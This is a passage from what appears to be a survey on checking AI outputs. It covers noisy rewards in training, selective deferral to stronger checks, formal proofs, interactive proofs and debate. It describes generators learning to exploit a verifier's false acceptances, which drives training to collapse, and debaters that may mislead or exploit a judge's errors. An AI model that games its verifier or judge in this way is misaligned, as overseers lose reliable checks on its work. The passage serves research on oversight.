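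When J is positive, the equation predicts that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Real training also stops at some point, so slower learning can lower final accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, as the survey reports them, accuracy reached 20.8% without errors. At a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

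The signal is usually weakest on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. J therefore cannot exceed 0.51 on the hardest quarter, and any false acceptances lower it further.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because training changes which answers the verifier receives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* added errors to an exact arithmetic checker. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers with a certain feature, the generator learned to avoid that feature and eventually caught up with training with an error-free checker. When the checker wrongly accepted answers with a certain feature, the generator learned to produce more of them, and accuracy ended at 64.3% in one case and 0.6% in another, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors.

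J measured before training was a poor predictor of collapse, which could happen even when the false positive rate started very low. In one run, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. By then almost every answer earned the full reward, so J was close to zero and learning stopped. The damage depended on how often the generator already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature earned.

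Rad and colleagues' prediction of perfect accuracy for any positive J depends on their assumption that the verifier errs independently each time, so a wrong answer gets a lower average reward than a correct one. Dorner and colleagues assume instead that the same answer always gets the same score, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. They prove that if training is free to move far from the original model, the ideal result matches drawing answers until the verifier accepts one, so accuracy stops at the verifier's precision. Buvanesh and colleagues found that much of a verifier's ranking error persists however often it repeats its judgment, which suggests that the verifier's precision often limits accuracy in training as well as in sampling.

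Adding some true outcomes during training helps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the exact checker at every tenth step turned plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a generator against a fixed reward model, the generator's true performance fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the reward model on a 10% stream of true outcomes, the generator's final performance was six times as high as with the fixed model. These experiments were small, and the remedy requires a way to establish the true outcomes.

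### Deferring to a stronger check

A stronger check might be an expert, an exact program or a model with a much larger budget. Kiyani and colleagues show when it is worth paying for. Count the price of one strong check as 1, and let a be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and b the cost of rejecting a correct one. If the verifier is calibrated and gives a score of s, the expected costs are:

- accept: a·(1 − s)
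- reject: b·s
- defer to the strong check: 1

The cheapest choice is to reject below 1/b, accept above 1 − 1/a and defer in between. If accepting a wrong answer costs as much as 10 strong checks and rejecting a correct one as much as 4, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.90. (If the lower threshold comes out above the upper one, deferring never pays.)

The rule therefore does not always defer on hard problems. If a verifier scores every hard answer 0.20, as in the earlier example, the rule with these values rejects all of them, including the correct ones. If rejecting a correct answer is considered as bad as running 10 strong checks, the lower threshold drops to 0.10 and the rule defers on every hard answer.

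Real scores are often miscalibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that learns the thresholds as it goes, called Selective Strong Verification. The user sets two targets: α for the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check, and β for the share of correct answers rejected without one. The method then repeats these steps:

1. The verifier scores an answer. If the score lies between the two thresholds, the answer goes to the strong check.
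2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system usually accepts the answer, but with a small probability q it audits the answer with the strong check. It audits answers below the lower threshold in the same way and rejects the rest.
3. Whenever the strong check runs, the system follows its verdict.
4. If the verdict is "wrong", the upper threshold moves. It rises by η·(1 − α)/q if the score was above it and otherwise falls by η·α/q, where η is a step size. If the verdict is "correct", the lower threshold falls by η·(1 − β)/q if the score was below it and otherwise rises by η·β/q. Between the thresholds q is 1, because the strong check always runs there.

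With α at 0.10 and η at 0.01, a wrong answer that scores above the upper threshold raises the threshold by 0.009/q, and one that scores below it lowers the threshold by 0.001/q. These changes balance when wrong answers score above the threshold at the target rate of one in ten. Dividing by q makes each audited answer also count for similar answers that the system did not audit.

Without random audits, the system could accept nearly everything and never find out that it was making mistakes. With them, Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay close to their targets for any sequence of problems and any verifier, however bad. With probability at least 1 − δ, each error rate exceeds its target by at most

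(1 + 2η/q)/(η·N) + √(2·ln(4/δ)/(N·q)) + ln(4/δ)/(3·N·q)

where N is the number of wrong answers so far for the first target and of correct answers for the second. This margin is wide at first. With q at 0.1, η at 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is 0.35 after 1,000 wrong answers and 0.03 after 100,000. The method did much better than this in practice. On MATH problems with both targets at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

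The selective method saves more strong checks when the verifier's scores are further from 0.5. On small 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, strongly checking every move solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The selective method solved 43.1% with 2.87, and the verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, strongly checking every answer reached 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem, while the selective method reached 60% with 2. Scores were on average 0.467 away from 0.5 on the easy MATH problems but only 0.358 away on the hardest ones, so more of the hard answers fell between the thresholds.

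The guarantee covers only the average over all problems, so most of the errors could fall on hard ones. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the rule uses only the score. A developer could set separate thresholds for hard problems, or defer every check that runs out of tokens, whatever its score. But deferral works only if a stronger check exists, as it did in the MATH experiments, which had an answer key.

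### Asking for a machine-checked proof

The user can require a certificate from the generator rather than judge its answer directly. The most general kind is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. A learned verifier then doesn't have to decide whether the argument is valid. The generator does the difficult work of constructing the proof, and the kernel applies the same rules however persuasively the generator writes.

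Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the user meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If someone wrote "revenue minus costs is never negative" using natural numbers, the generator could prove it for every company, even those that lose money. A statement is also empty if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows and the kernel will accept the proof.

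Such mistakes are common. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit that reported 4,833 flaws in five formal benchmarks, including empty statements and unprovable ones. The paper also cites a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them. The system's precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong despite their formal proofs.

Formal checking still saves the user a lot of work, because the statement they need to read is usually much shorter than its proof. They also need to read the definitions behind the statement, because a kernel would not have caught the misread terms in Feng and colleagues' Erdős audit. Imperfect translation can also be good enough for training. When researchers rewarded a generator only if a Lean proof supported its most common answer, three models did about as well as when trained with the answer key. In one comparison,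 the average scores over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56.

Formal proof is also limited because some true claims, such as that a route is the shortest, may have no short proof, and many claims have no satisfactory formal version. Reddy M and Karmakar give the example "this drug target is promising", which depends on experiments. They also point out that a format designed for checking may exclude sound ideas that are hard to formalise.

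### Interactive proofs and debate

When a written proof would be too long, a weak checker may still be able to question a powerful prover that it does not trust. This is an interactive proof. It can establish, for instance, that no assignment meets a list of conditions, which has no known short certificate. Take the conditions "A is true or B is true", "A is false" and "B is false". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and combine the conditions into a polynomial that equals 1 if an assignment meets them all and 0 if it does not:

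g(a, b) = (a + b − ab) · (1 − a) · (1 − b)

The prover claims that g adds up to 0 over the four possible assignments.

1. The prover sends h(x) = x(1 − x) and claims that it equals g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 0.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and calculates h(5) = −20. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends k(y) = −4(5 − 4y)(1 − y) and claims that it equals g(5, y). The checker confirms that k(0) + k(1) = −20.
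4. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and calculates g(5, 3) = −56 itself. This matches k(3), so it accepts.

If some assignment did meet the conditions, the true h(0) + h(1) would be at least 1, so the prover would have to send a false polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the false one almost always gives a wrong value at a random point. The prover must then send another false polynomial in the next round, and the checker's own calculation at the end exposes the error. The method takes only n rounds to cover the 2ⁿ assignments of n variables. In 1990, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

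The guarantee for a verifier with fixed compute assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake in its own small part of the work. An ordinary program can meet that condition, but a learned verifier may make arithmetic errors or accept a confident assurance instead of doing the arithmetic. The claim must also be an exact formula, which rules out most arguments in ordinary language. The prover may need an enormous amount of computation.

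Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to give a judge similar help with ordinary arguments. Two strong models defend opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If their values differ, the first mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After ten such questions a single step remains, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking only that step, provided that one of the debaters is right throughout.

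This works because the honest debater can find the faulty step. But in a long informal argument, the debater may know the conclusion is false, perhaps from a counterexample, without knowing which step is wrong. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the debater has to guess, the judge will examine a sound step 99.9% of the time and may conclude the argument holds.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early experiments judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser assigned to a random side, and more accurate still when the debaters were stronger. The paper warns that these gains may not last as questions get harder, especially if debaters rely on intuitions they cannot fully explain. If arguing for the truth then brings less of an advantage, both sides may turn to misleading arguments. This gets worse if the judge makes errors that debaters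 can learn to exploit, which is also why false positives are dangerous in training.

Prover–verifier games, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check, have the same weakness. In one version, another model learns to write convincing wrong solutions so that the verifier can practice rejecting them. Reddy M and Karmakar cite evidence that this training also makes solutions easier for people to check. But a learned verifier's reliability depends on its training on such examples, and it does not have the guarantee that an interactive proof provides.

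A judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, as Kong and colleagues' verifiers can, so correct verdicts alone are weak evidence that debate works. Recchia and colleagues therefore built datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects in which experts marked or described the errors. One test contains only arguments with the correct verdict on whether a program is right but a wrong account of its errors. The model being tested has to explain what is wrong with the argument, which it cannot do by guessing the verdict.
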